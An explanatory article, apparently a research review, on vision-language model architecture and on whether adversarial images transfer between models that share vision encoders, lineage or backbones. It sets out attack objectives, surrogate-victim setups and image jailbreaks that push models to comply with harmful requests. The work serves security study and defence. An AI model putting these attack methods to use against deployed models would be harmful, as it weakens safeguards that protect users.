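# Shared Vision Encoders and Model Lineage as Predictors of Adversarial Image Transfer

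## How vision-language models are built and how adversarial images transfer between them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and answers in text, for example by captioning a photograph or answering a question about a chart. Developers usually build a VLM from one network already trained on images and another already trained on text, and train a small third network to connect them.

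An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer or one the attacker chose. Sometimes the image also works on a second model that wasn't used to make it, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker target a model without having access to it. Many vision-language models contain the same ready-made parts, which are an obvious possible cause of transfer, but two models can also resemble each other in other ways.

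### From pixels to text

The standard VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. A connector (some papers call it a projector or adapter) maps those vectors into the input space of a language model. The language model itself, here called the language backbone, then writes the answer. With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the connector and $h$ for the backbone, the output for an image $x$ and a text prompt $q$ is

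$$F(x,q)=h\big(g(f(x)),\,q\big),$$

which is, in slightly different letters, how Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write it. As late as October 2026, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, still described this as the blueprint that most multimodal language models follow.

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example, because it is simple and because many attack studies use it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from an encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14, a two-layer connector and the language model Vicuna, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the 7-billion version an image passes through these stages:

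| Stage | What comes out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Resized image | three colour values per pixel | 3 × 336 × 336 |
| Division into patches | a 24 × 24 grid of squares, 14 pixels a side | 576 patches |
| Vision encoder, 24 layers | one feature vector per patch | 576 × 1,024 |
| Connector, 2 layers | one "visual token" per patch | 576 × 4,096 |
| Input to the language backbone, 32 layers | visual tokens joined to *M* text tokens | (576 + *M*) × 4,096 |

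*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) explains that the connector's output width of 4,096 matches the vectors Vicuna-7B uses for words, so the backbone can process image patches and words in one sequence. Only the connector has to fit the backbone. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a LLaVA-1.5 with a wider language model, in which the connector converts the same 576 × 1,024 encoder output into vectors of 5,120 numbers. In both versions, the backbone receives all its information about the picture through those 576 vectors. If an attacker can distort them, no later part of the model has a clean copy to compare them with.

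CLIP also produces one extra vector, the class token, which summarizes the whole image. VLMs typically rely on the patch vectors and leave out the class token. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this in its attack design.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in two stages. They first trained only the connector, on 558,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and the language backbone together on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that the encoder stays frozen in this design. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 therefore has the same weights as the one anyone can download.

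Other developers change the encoder after they adopt it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that starts from published SigLIP-2 weights and is then trained further on images of varying resolution, so VLMs said to use "the same encoder" may have different encoder weights. A few recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts the image into 48-by-48-pixel squares and passes each through a single linear map into the language model. Harwath and colleagues found that the model's first 12 layers still behave much like an encoder, in that the representation of an image there hardly depends on the accompanying text. Such a model may well have something that works like a vision encoder, but it has no encoder taken from a public source that another VLM could also have used.

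### CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder were trained together to match images with their captions in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training pushed the vectors of true pairs towards the same direction and those of mismatched pairs apart. As a result, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up close together in one shared space.

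Google DeepMind's SigLIP keeps the idea and changes the question. In CLIP, each image poses a multiple-choice problem with every caption in the batch as an option. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, instead treat each combination of image and caption as its own yes-or-no question: do these two belong together? Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length one. The losses that training reduces are then

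$$\ell_i^{\text{CLIP}}=-\log\frac{e^{\tau u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau u_i\cdot v_j}},\qquad \ell_{ij}^{\text{SigLIP}}=\log\!\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(\tau u_i\cdot v_j+b)}\right),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is $1$ for a true pair and $-1$ otherwise, and $\tau$ and $b$ are numbers that the model learns. (CLIP adds the mirror image of its loss, with each caption choosing among images.) The practical gain is that SigLIP needs no sum over the whole batch, which saves memory. For the question of transfer, it matters more that Zhai and colleagues trained on a different collection of images, WebLI. CLIP and SigLIP have similar goals, but neither their weights nor their training sets are the same.

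Meta's DINOv2 is trained without text. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million images using two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student receives one crop of an image and is trained to match the teacher's output for another crop, as well as the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so an encoder trained on captions may lose pixel-level detail. However, DINOv2's features have no built-in link to words. Some VLMs run it alongside SigLIP and use both sets of features.

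According to *Scope* (2025), VLMs most often use encoders trained on captions, especially CLIP and SigLIP. One reason is that these encoders' features already reflect distinctions that people put into words. Another is that reusing an encoder takes far less compute than training one. The largest CLIP vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues combined the trained encoder with a trained language model to make LLaVA-1.5 in about 26 hours on 8 GPUs, or about 200 GPU-hours. Their GPUs were newer and faster, but that explains little of the difference. Encoders and language models are also easy to swap. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues used one training recipe to join 70 encoders to each of three small language models, which produced 210 VLMs.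 As a result, many of the models an attacker might target share a handful of public encoders.

### Adversarial images, surrogates and victims

To make an adversarial image, an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a clean image $x$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the change to any pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. The attacker can coordinate these small changes across all 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 image. Budgets vary between and within studies. Mei and colleagues use 2/255 and 4/255 against VLMs that contain the encoder they attack, and 16/255 when they test the images on other kinds of encoder. A success at 16/255 is weaker evidence of a close relation between two models than the same success at 4/255.

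The attacker finds the perturbation $\delta$ by repeatedly computing how each pixel affects some objective and adjusting the pixels slightly. This requires access to a model's weights. The model whose weights the attacker uses is called the surrogate, and the different model on which the attacker then tries the image is called the victim.

Zhang and colleagues point out that when the surrogate is only an encoder, an attack must meet two conditions to transfer: the perturbation must disturb the victim's encoder, and that disturbance must carry through the victim's connector and language backbone and change the answer. A victim that contains exactly the surrogate encoder meets the first condition automatically. Some authors call this a "gray-box" attack because the attacker already has part of the victim. Success in this case is weaker evidence of transfer than success against a victim with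 a different encoder.

### The two attack objectives

An embedding attack uses the vision encoder alone. In its untargeted form the attacker only wants the features to stop resembling those of the original image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big).$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the attack turns the features away from where they were. It does not specify what the model should see instead. In the targeted form the attacker picks a second image $x^{*}$ and pulls the features towards it:

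$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x^{*})\big).$$

If this succeeds, a VLM shown a picture of a dog might describe the truck in $x^{*}$. With CLIP or SigLIP, the target can also be a sentence, because each has a text encoder that maps into the same space as its image encoder. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because the description must match the target rather than just be wrong. Their transfer is also more informative, because it shows that the victim extracted roughly the same wrong content from the image as the surrogate did.

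The attacker has to decide which features go into $f$. Mei and colleagues argue for the patch vectors rather than the class token, because the patch vectors are what the VLM uses. They also give a proof that changes to the features pass through the connector. If the connector is a single matrix $W$, a change of size $\Delta$ in the features produces a change of at least $\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\Delta$ in the visual tokens, where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any direction. As long as that factor is above zero, some of the change always reaches the visual tokens. However, LLaVA-1.5's connector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so the proof does not strictly cover it, and a language model can receive altered tokens and still give the same answer. The proof also does not address victims with a different encoder.

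A whole-model attack runs the optimization through encoder, connector and language backbone together. The attacker chooses the text $y_n$ that the model should produce in reply to each prompt $q_n$ and makes that text as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{n}\log p\big(y_n\mid x+\delta,\,q_n\big).$$

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, use this objective for jailbreaks, which are images that make a model comply with harmful requests. They optimize a single image for all their pairs of harmful prompts and compliant replies. When they attack several surrogates at once, the objective also sums over the surrogates. Their formula optimizes the whole image and includes no perturbation budget. Attackers can also use an untargeted version of the objective, which makes the correct answer as unlikely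 as possible.

The whole-model attack gives far more control over the output, but it ties the image to particular prompts and takes longer to compute. Mei and colleagues needed 8.5 hours for an embedding attack on a set of captioning images and estimated 41.9 hours for a strong whole-model attack on the same set. An embedding attack never involves a language backbone, so whether the victim shares a backbone with another model should not affect how well the image fits the victim. A whole-model attack fits the image to all three parts together, so a match in one part could help, but it might not if the image depends on how the parts interact.

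### How studies measure success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which the attack has its intended effect. This definition doesn't specify how to judge success. For classification and question answering, Zhang and colleagues count only cases where the victim model answered correctly on the clean image and wrongly on the adversarial one. For captions, which have no single correct answer, they use another model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

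An ASR means little without the victim's error rate on clean images. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong on clean images and 45 wrong on adversarial ones. A study that counts every wrong answer can report an ASR of 45%, even though the attack added only 15 errors. Counting only changes from right to wrong, as Zhang and colleagues do, removes most of this problem, but a VLM may also change an answer because it samples its words at random or because the image contains harmless noise. Judged captions are more prone to this problem. In the main results of Zhang and colleagues, the rows for clean images have no ASR, so it is hard to tell how much of a low captioning score would occur without an attack.

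CIDEr scores a model's caption by comparing it with several that people wrote for the same image. It rewards shared words and short phrases, with more weight on the rarer ones, and scores can exceed 100. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 115.5 on clean images from the COCO collection and 7.1 after Mei and colleagues attack its own encoder with a budget of 4/255. Comparing the two scores shows the size of the effect, but CIDEr cannot show whether the new caption matches a target.

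Jailbreaks are usually measured by how harmful a judge rates the replies. Schaeffer and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and useful to the requester each reply was. The starting score matters here too, because without an effective attack their models already scored about 15% in one experiment and about 30% in another. A victim model's score of 40% would therefore be a rise of about 25 points in the first experiment but only about 10 in the second.

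### Four candidate predictors

Four relationships between surrogate and victim could make transfer likely:

- The two models may use the same vision encoder, so that whatever distorts the surrogate's features distorts the victim's too.
- They may have the same language backbone, which would then respond to similar visual tokens in a similar way.
- They may share a lineage, meaning that both descend from one set of trained weights and have kept much of it.
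- They may have learned from similar data or with similar objectives, and so have come to represent images alike without having any weights in common.

Most embedding attacks rely on the first of these. Zhang and colleagues observe that such studies usually assume the victim's encoder is identical or very similar to the surrogate's. A related, more general claim is that attacks on an encoder's embedding transfer within encoder families (encoders related by weights or by training recipe) but rarely between them.

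## What it means for two models to share a vision encoder

Two VLMs can both name CLIP as their vision encoder and still turn the same picture into different vectors. Developers use the name for one particular file of weights, for a training method, and for a whole group of models from several organisations. Attack studies are often just as loose. The "highly similar" encoder that many of them assume in the victim, as Zhang and colleagues put it, could stand in almost any of these relations to the surrogate's:

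| Relation | Example pair | What the two encoders have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B | every parameter |
| Same weights, another resolution | CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 and at 336 pixels | starting weights, data and objective |
| Same weights, changed in VLM training | SigLIP 2 and the encoder of Qwen3-VL | starting weights |
| Same weights, adversarially fine-tuned | CLIP ViT-L/14 and its FARE version | starting weights, and similar features on clean images |
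| Same recipe, another size or dataset | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14; OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP | objective, plus either the data or the network design |
| Related recipe | CLIP and SigLIP; CLIP and EVA-CLIP | training on images with captions |
| Unrelated recipe | CLIP and DINOv2 | at most the network design |

The top four rows are cases of lineage, and the pairs in the bottom three share no weights. The rows are ordered by how the encoders were produced, not by how similarly they behave, so two encoders low in the table could in principle respond to a perturbation more similarly than two higher up.

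### Pairs that descend from the same weights

Liu and colleagues put one frozen CLIP encoder into both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Google did the same with a version of SigLIP in the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Yang and colleagues' test models pair each frozen encoder with three language backbones. Two models with identical encoder weights compute exactly the same features for any image, altered or not, if they prepare the image the same way and take features from the same layer. But models differ in how they resize, crop and tile images, and in which layers they take features from. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a model that adds features from three depths of its encoder to the first three layers of its language backbone, so an attack on the encoder's final output targets only part of what the backbone receives.

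Even with identical features, the language backbone may rely on different parts of the image than the encoder attends to most. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that rank highest in an attention map of CLIP ViT-L/14 with the top 20% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. The intersection over union of the two sets was 0.112, almost the same as the 0.111 or so expected from two random sets. Attention maps are a crude guide to what a model uses, but the result suggests that models with the same encoder don't necessarily use images in the same way.

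OpenAI released two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, one trained on 224-pixel images and the other made by training that network for one more pass over the data at 336 pixels. OpenFlamingo, an early open VLM, uses the 224-pixel version, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel one. Their weights are closely related, but the first divides an image into 16 × 16 patches and the second into 24 × 24, so the patch boundaries fall in different places on the same picture. An attacker's image also has to be resized, which blends neighbouring pixels and may weaken the perturbation. Because both versions are called "CLIP ViT-L/14", they are easy to mistake for the same encoder. Mei and colleagues, for example, count 16 × 16 patches in their analysis of CLIP ViT-L/14, which fits the 224-pixel version, whereas an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has 24 × 24.

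Training inside a VLM can change an encoder far more. Alibaba froze Qwen3-VL's encoder only during a first stage of 67 billion tokens, then trained all parts of the model together on about 2.1 trillion. It started the 2B and 4B models from a SigLIP 2 encoder with 300 million parameters and the larger models from one with 400 million. The encoders in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B therefore started out the same, but each was then trained with a different language backbone. Calling both "SigLIP 2" hides any differences that arose during that training.

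Adversarial fine-tuning is a special case because it aims to change the very behaviour that an attack exploits. FARE, a method that Mei and colleagues discuss, needs no labels. It trains a copy $f'$ of the original encoder $f$ so that the copy's output for a perturbed image stays close to the original's output for the clean one:

$$\min_{f'}\;\sum_{x}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|f'_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta)-f_{\text{cls}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

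The subscript marks the class token. The copy should behave almost like the original on clean images, so a developer can swap it into an existing VLM without retraining the connector. The two should differ as much as training allows on perturbed images, so comparing their features on clean images would overstate how similarly they respond to attack.

### Pairs with a similar recipe

OpenAI trained CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 on the same images with the same objective, but started each from separate random weights. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers and divides each image into 16×16-pixel patches, while ViT-L/14 has 24 layers and uses 14×14-pixel patches.

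The opposite case is the same architecture trained on different data. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) lists an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 next to OpenAI's. Both have exactly 149,620,737 parameters, counting the text encoder, and both take 224-pixel images. But OpenAI trained its version on a private dataset, and the OpenCLIP version was trained on DataComp, which is public, so their weights are unrelated. Meta's MetaCLIP and Apple's DFN are also examples of this case. Meta tried to reconstruct how OpenAI had selected its data, and Apple trained a separate network to filter image-caption pairs.

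SigLIP differs from CLIP in its loss, training images and architecture. The published SigLIP encoders have no class token, so an attack written for CLIP's class token has no direct equivalent to target. If an attack fails to transfer between the published CLIP and SigLIP weights, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 network with SigLIP's loss on LAION-400M, another public collection, and kept the class token and the text encoder's design. Comparing this model with the study's OpenCLIP models, which have the same architecture, comes close to testing the effect of the loss alone.

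EVA-CLIP is closely related to OpenAI's CLIP, even though the two share no weights. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence first trained a network to predict CLIP's features for hidden parts of an image, then trained it on captions in the usual way, so CLIP's outputs influenced the weights EVA-CLIP learned.

DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, is unrelated to CLIP. It has its own descendants, such as the pathology-slide encoder described in *OpenMidnight* (2026), which starts from DINOv2's weights. Like CLIP, DINOv2 comes in a ViT-L/14 version. That label specifies only the network size and patch size, so two models that both report a "ViT-L/14 encoder" may have nothing else in common.

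### Encoders in open-weight models

The models in the following table include the usual victims in attack studies and some of the main open-weight releases of 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Encoder and origin of its weights | During VLM training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | frozen |
| OpenFlamingo-9B (2023) | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | frozen |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 in most versions | frozen |
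| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, taken over from BLIP-2 | frozen |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | trained |
| Qwen-VL (2023) | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | trained, then frozen for the last stage |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | Alibaba's own, from scratch | trained |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | SigLIP, 400M parameters | frozen |
| Llama 4 (2025) | based on MetaCLIP | adapted separately with a frozen Llama model |
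| InternVL3 (2025) | InternViT, 300M or 6B parameters | trained |
| Kimi-VL (2025) | MoonViT, started from SigLIP 400M | trained |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | SigLIP 2, 300M or 400M parameters | frozen for the first stage, then trained |
| Ministral 3 (2025) | Mistral's own, copied from Mistral Small 3.1 | frozen |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | MoonViT-3D, started from SigLIP | trained |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | MoonViT-V2, from scratch | trained |
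| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | DeepSeek-ViT, from scratch | trained beforehand with a separate 4B language model |
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | no separate encoder | – |

In 2023, an attacker with OpenAI's CLIP and EVA-CLIP had the exact or nearly exact encoder of many open VLMs. By 2025, SigLIP had become a common starting point. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that Moonshot AI initialized from the 400-million-parameter SigLIP and then trained further, and the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes another with the same kind of origin. *Penguin-VL* (2026) traces a third, VL3-NaViT, back to SigLIP. Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2, which Google trained separately with additional objectives, so its encoder and Kimi-VL's come from related recipes but have no common ancestor.

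In 2026, two of the largest open-weight developers trained their own vision encoders. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an encoder that DeepSeek trained from scratch on about 47 billion image-text pairs, then on 236 billion tokens together with a language model that it later discarded. For Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped initializing its encoder from SigLIP. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on Moonshot's technical report, attributes the change to training stability. It reports that starting from SigLIP kept the encoder's gradients larger throughout joint training, with frequent spikes, and that the new encoder did equally well on vision tests. According to *MoonViT V2*, a model page for the new encoder, Moonshot started it from random weights and trained it jointly with the language model to predict the next token.

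Smaller developers have good reason not to train an encoder from scratch. One experiment in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) joined small language models to an encoder with the 400-million-parameter SigLIP layout but random weights. The researchers measured how much the image helped the model predict text in scanned documents and screen layouts. They had decided in advance to stop unless either value reached 0.10 nats after 6 billion tokens. Both stayed below 0.01, although training the encoder tripled the cost of the run. An independent encoder may need less training data if it starts from a language model's weights. *Penguin-VL* reports an encoder of this kind that needed about 240 million samples, compared with more than 40 billion for VL3-NaViT if SigLIP's own training is counted.

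The largest developers therefore seem to be moving towards training their own encoders, but not uniformly. Alibaba trained an encoder from scratch for Qwen2.5-VL, then went back to a public one for Qwen3-VL. Training recipes have also stayed more similar than weights. DeepSeek, for example, trained its new encoder with SigLIP's loss on images with text from the web. A public encoder is now less likely to be an exact copy of the one in a leading open model, but an attacker can still download that model's own encoder because its weights are open. That encoder will also match the one in any other model that reuses it unchanged. The three sizes of Ministral 3, for example, share the same frozen encoder but have separately trained connectors.

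### What is known about closed models

The developers of the leading closed models have published very little that shows where their encoders fit in this scheme. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture. Google wrote in its first Gemini report, published the same year, that the model's visual encoding drew on its earlier models Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI, and that Gemini was trained on several kinds of input from the beginning. These statements link Gemini to earlier research but don't identify the weights its encoder used. Anthropic's system cards for Claude 3 and Claude 4 cover capabilities and safety tests but don't describe a vision encoder.

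A company's open models are weak evidence of which vision encoder its closed models use. Google's use of SigLIP in Gemma 3 might suggest that Gemini uses it too, but Google has released Gemma 4 models both with and without a separate encoder, so the design varies even within one product line. Inferring the encoder from a successful attack would be circular, because whether a shared encoder explains such successes is the point in dispute. Zhang and colleagues treat the victim's encoder as unknown when they attack commercial models, which is the safer assumption.

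### Hard cases

Kimi K2.5's vision encoder descends from SigLIP but was trained heavily afterward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes about 1 trillion tokens of training for the encoder alongside a small language model, followed by about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images in which the encoder and the main language model learned together. In the first of these stages, Moonshot used only caption prediction and dropped the contrastive loss, which matches image vectors to text vectors and which Moonshot had kept for Kimi-VL. Kwai kept both SigLIP's contrastive loss and its text encoder while adapting Keye-VL's encoder to images of any size. Keye-VL's features have therefore probably stayed closer to SigLIP's than Kimi K2.5's have, though only a direct comparison could confirm it.

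An encoder described as "frozen" can also differ from the original public model, as Gemma 3's does. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder takes images of 896 × 896 pixels and stays frozen while the language model trains. But Google fine-tuned the encoder on visual-assistant data before freezing it, and the public SigLIP checkpoint behind Keye-VL takes 384-pixel images. The three Gemma 3 models have identical encoders, but an attacker who downloads the original SigLIP gets only a closely related one.

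In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The smaller InternVL3 models use InternViT-300M, which the research group OpenGVLab distilled from its own 6-billion-parameter encoder. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, but it is trained to imitate the teacher's features. OpenGVLab initialized the student from OpenAI's 336-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder of LLaVA-1.5. InternVL3-14B and LLaVA-1.5 therefore have a common ancestor, though their names don't show it. It's unclear how much of that ancestor remains after distillation and joint training.

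**A model with two encoders.** Schaeffer and colleagues attacked VLMs from a research collection called Prismatic, some of which combine SigLIP with DINOv2. These models place the two feature vectors for each patch side by side and pass them to the connector. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes that a perturbation causes in the SigLIP and DINOv2 features, the first layer of the connector receives

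$$W_1\Delta_1+W_2\Delta_2 ,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the parts of its weight matrix that apply to each encoder. An attacker who uses SigLIP alone controls $\Delta_1$ and leaves $\Delta_2$ to chance. The language backbone still has nearly clean DINOv2 features to draw on if $\Delta_2$ is small. Such a victim shares an encoder with the surrogate in the strictest sense, and a failed attack on it would say little about victims that have SigLIP only. Studies should name both encoders for these models.

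Gemma 4 12B has no separate vision encoder. The language model's early layers do the encoder's job, and it is hard to say where that job ends. Harwath and colleagues' evidence points to the first 12 layers, but *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that corrupting the internal vectors at image positions strongly affects the answer up to layer 22. In Chameleon, an earlier Meta model that mixes image and text tokens from the start, the effect begins to fade between layers 8 and 11. Anyone running an embedding attack on Gemma 4 12B would have to choose a layer of the language model to target. For two models of this type, sharing an "encoder" is the same as sharing a language backbone, so no experiment could separate the two.

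Chameleon has a separate image component, a tokenizer, which replaces each part of the image with an entry from a fixed list of codes. Yang and colleagues count tokenizers as vision encoders, which seems right for questions of transfer because two models can share a tokenizer. Small perturbations affect a tokenizer differently, though, because a change too small to alter any code never reaches the language model.

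Matching dimensions don't prove that two encoders share weights. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists an encoder with 27 layers, a width of 1,152, 16 attention heads and a feed-forward width of 4,304, the same dimensions as the 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* But Gemma 4's encoder has 550 million parameters, while the SigLIP one has about 413 million. One extra 1,152 × 4,304 matrix in each layer would add 134 million, nearly the whole difference, so Google probably changed the design of the feed-forward blocks. The published SigLIP weights would not fill such a network without modification, and Google may have reused some of them or none.

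## Embedding attacks within and across encoder families

Early attacks on VLMs mostly assumed that the surrogate and the victim shared an encoder. In AttackVLM (2023), Zhao and colleagues used a public encoder such as CLIP as the surrogate and moved an image's overall embedding towards that of a target, which was either a sentence or a picture that a text-to-image model had generated from the sentence. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) later used AttackVLM as a baseline. It describes its setting as black-box, but uses each open-weight victim's own vision encoder as the surrogate. With a budget of 8/255, the picture version raised the similarity between LLaVA's captions and the target sentences from 0.45 to 0.69. This is good evidence that the attack works when the victim's encoder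 is known, but it doesn't show whether the attack works on other encoders.

In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) more explicitly limited their claim of transfer to VLMs that use the same image encoder. Their method, VT-Attack, combines three objectives. It pushes each patch vector away from its clean value and from the centre of its original group of similar patches, and it pushes the class token away from the embedding of the image's caption. Later studies often use VT-Attack for comparison.

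*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) is an early source for the other half of the claim, that attacks rarely cross between families. Its "illusions" are inputs altered to match the embedding of an unrelated input of another kind, such as an image that matches the wrong text. Illusions made on one surrogate transferred well within a model architecture but not across architectures. The victims were embedding models, not VLMs. ImageBind builds on a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP builds on a convolutional one. Illusions that failed on the finished AudioCLIP worked on a partly trained checkpoint, which was probably still close to CLIP. Illusions made on two surrogates at once matched their targets in both victims. So images that fool both kinds of encoder do exist, but an attack on one encoder doesn't select for them.

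### The argument for a family effect

Zhang and colleagues define transfer for one image and question at a time. Let $f_V$, $g_V$ and $h_V$ be the victim's encoder, connector and language backbone. A perturbation $\delta$ made on a surrogate encoder transfers if

$$h_V\big(g_V(f_V(x+\delta)),\,q\big)\neq y,$$

where $y$ is the right answer to question $q$. Disturbing the victim's encoder is what they call *cross-encoder transfer*, and carrying that disturbance through to a different answer is *encoder-to-model transfer*. As written, the definition also counts images on which the victim was wrong from the start.

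Cross-encoder transfer is automatic when the two encoders are identical, but nothing comparable holds for different ones. A small perturbation changes an encoder's features by roughly

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each feature responds to each pixel value. The attacker looks for a $\delta$ that the surrogate's matrix $J_S$ turns into a large change. A 224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, which leaves plenty of room for perturbations that move one encoder's features a lot and another's hardly at all. Whether two encoders have the same weak directions depends on how they were trained, and only experiments can settle it.

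### From changed features to a changed answer

For the step through the connector, Mei and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\Delta$ for a single matrix $W$, where $\Delta$ is the total size of the feature change.

A connector that triples the first of two features and multiplies the second by 0.6 has $\sigma_{\min}=0.6$. A change of 10 in the first feature becomes 30, and a change of 10 in the second becomes 6. No change of size 10 can come out smaller than 6. Mei and colleagues measured a $\sigma_{\min}$ of about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. If an attack moves each of 576 patch vectors by 10, the total change is $\sqrt{576}\times 10=240$, and the visual tokens would move by at least $0.597\times 240\approx 143$.

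The bound requires a linear connector whose output is at least as wide as its input. LLaVA-1.5's connector includes a nonlinear step, which can remove a difference between inputs. One common type of nonlinear step replaces every negative number with zero, so inputs of −1 and −5 give the same output. Cao and colleagues describe the Q-Former, the connector in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which uses attention to condense all the patch vectors into 32 output vectors. This much compression has to map some different inputs to the same output, so no lower bound of this kind can hold for a Q-Former.

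Even when an attack changes the visual tokens, the model's answer may stay the same. With a budget of 4/255, Mei and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B's own encoder cut the model's caption score by 94%. An attack of the same strength cut its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, by only about half, from 74.5% to 38.4%. They found that the backbone attends more to the prompt text when answering questions than when writing captions (0.47 against 0.35 on average) and slightly less to the image (0.08 against 0.10). Many VQAv2 questions also have a likely answer that a model can guess without the image.

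For captions, though, attacking the encoder alone seems to be enough. Mei and colleagues also tried attacking the encoder and the backbone's internal vectors together. At 4/255, this joint attack left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a COCO score of 7.3, compared with 7.1 for the encoder-only attack, and took almost four times as long.

**Which features the attacker moves.** AttackVLM and similar methods act on the class token, which most VLMs don't use. Mei and colleagues estimate how much of such a change reaches the patch vectors. In one attention layer, each of $n$ patches takes about $1/(n+1)$ of its new content from each token. By their calculation, a change of size $s$ in the class token moves each patch by at most about $3s/n$, and all the patches together by at most about

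$$\sqrt{n}\cdot\frac{3s}{n}=\frac{3s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 256 patches, that is 19% of the original change. The estimate assumes that attention is spread almost evenly and that one matrix in the layer barely stretches its input. Mei and colleagues measured a stretch of 1.23 for that matrix, which raises the 3 to about 4 and the share to 25%. Real attention is often far from even, so the exact figure is unreliable, but their experiment is consistent with the direction of the estimate. At 4/255, attacking only the class token left LLaVA-1.5 with a caption score of 25.5, against 7.1 for attacking only the patch vectors. An attack can therefore do poorly because it targets the wrong features, even when the surrogate and victim have the same encoder.

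Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, found an even larger effect of this kind. They computed one perturbation per encoder, with a budget of 16/255, and added it unchanged to every image. They counted a success when the victim's answer differed enough in meaning from its answer to the clean image. Against LLaVA-1.5, a perturbation that targeted the final embedding of the victim's own encoder succeeded on 26.9% of images in a classification task, compared with 9.4% when the question was simply repeated on clean images. A perturbation that targeted the content vectors inside the same encoder's middle attention layers succeeded on 96.1%. Finding one perturbation that works on all images is harder than finding one for each image, so 26.9% understates what ordinary embedding attacks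 can do, but the result shows that having the victim's exact encoder doesn't guarantee success.

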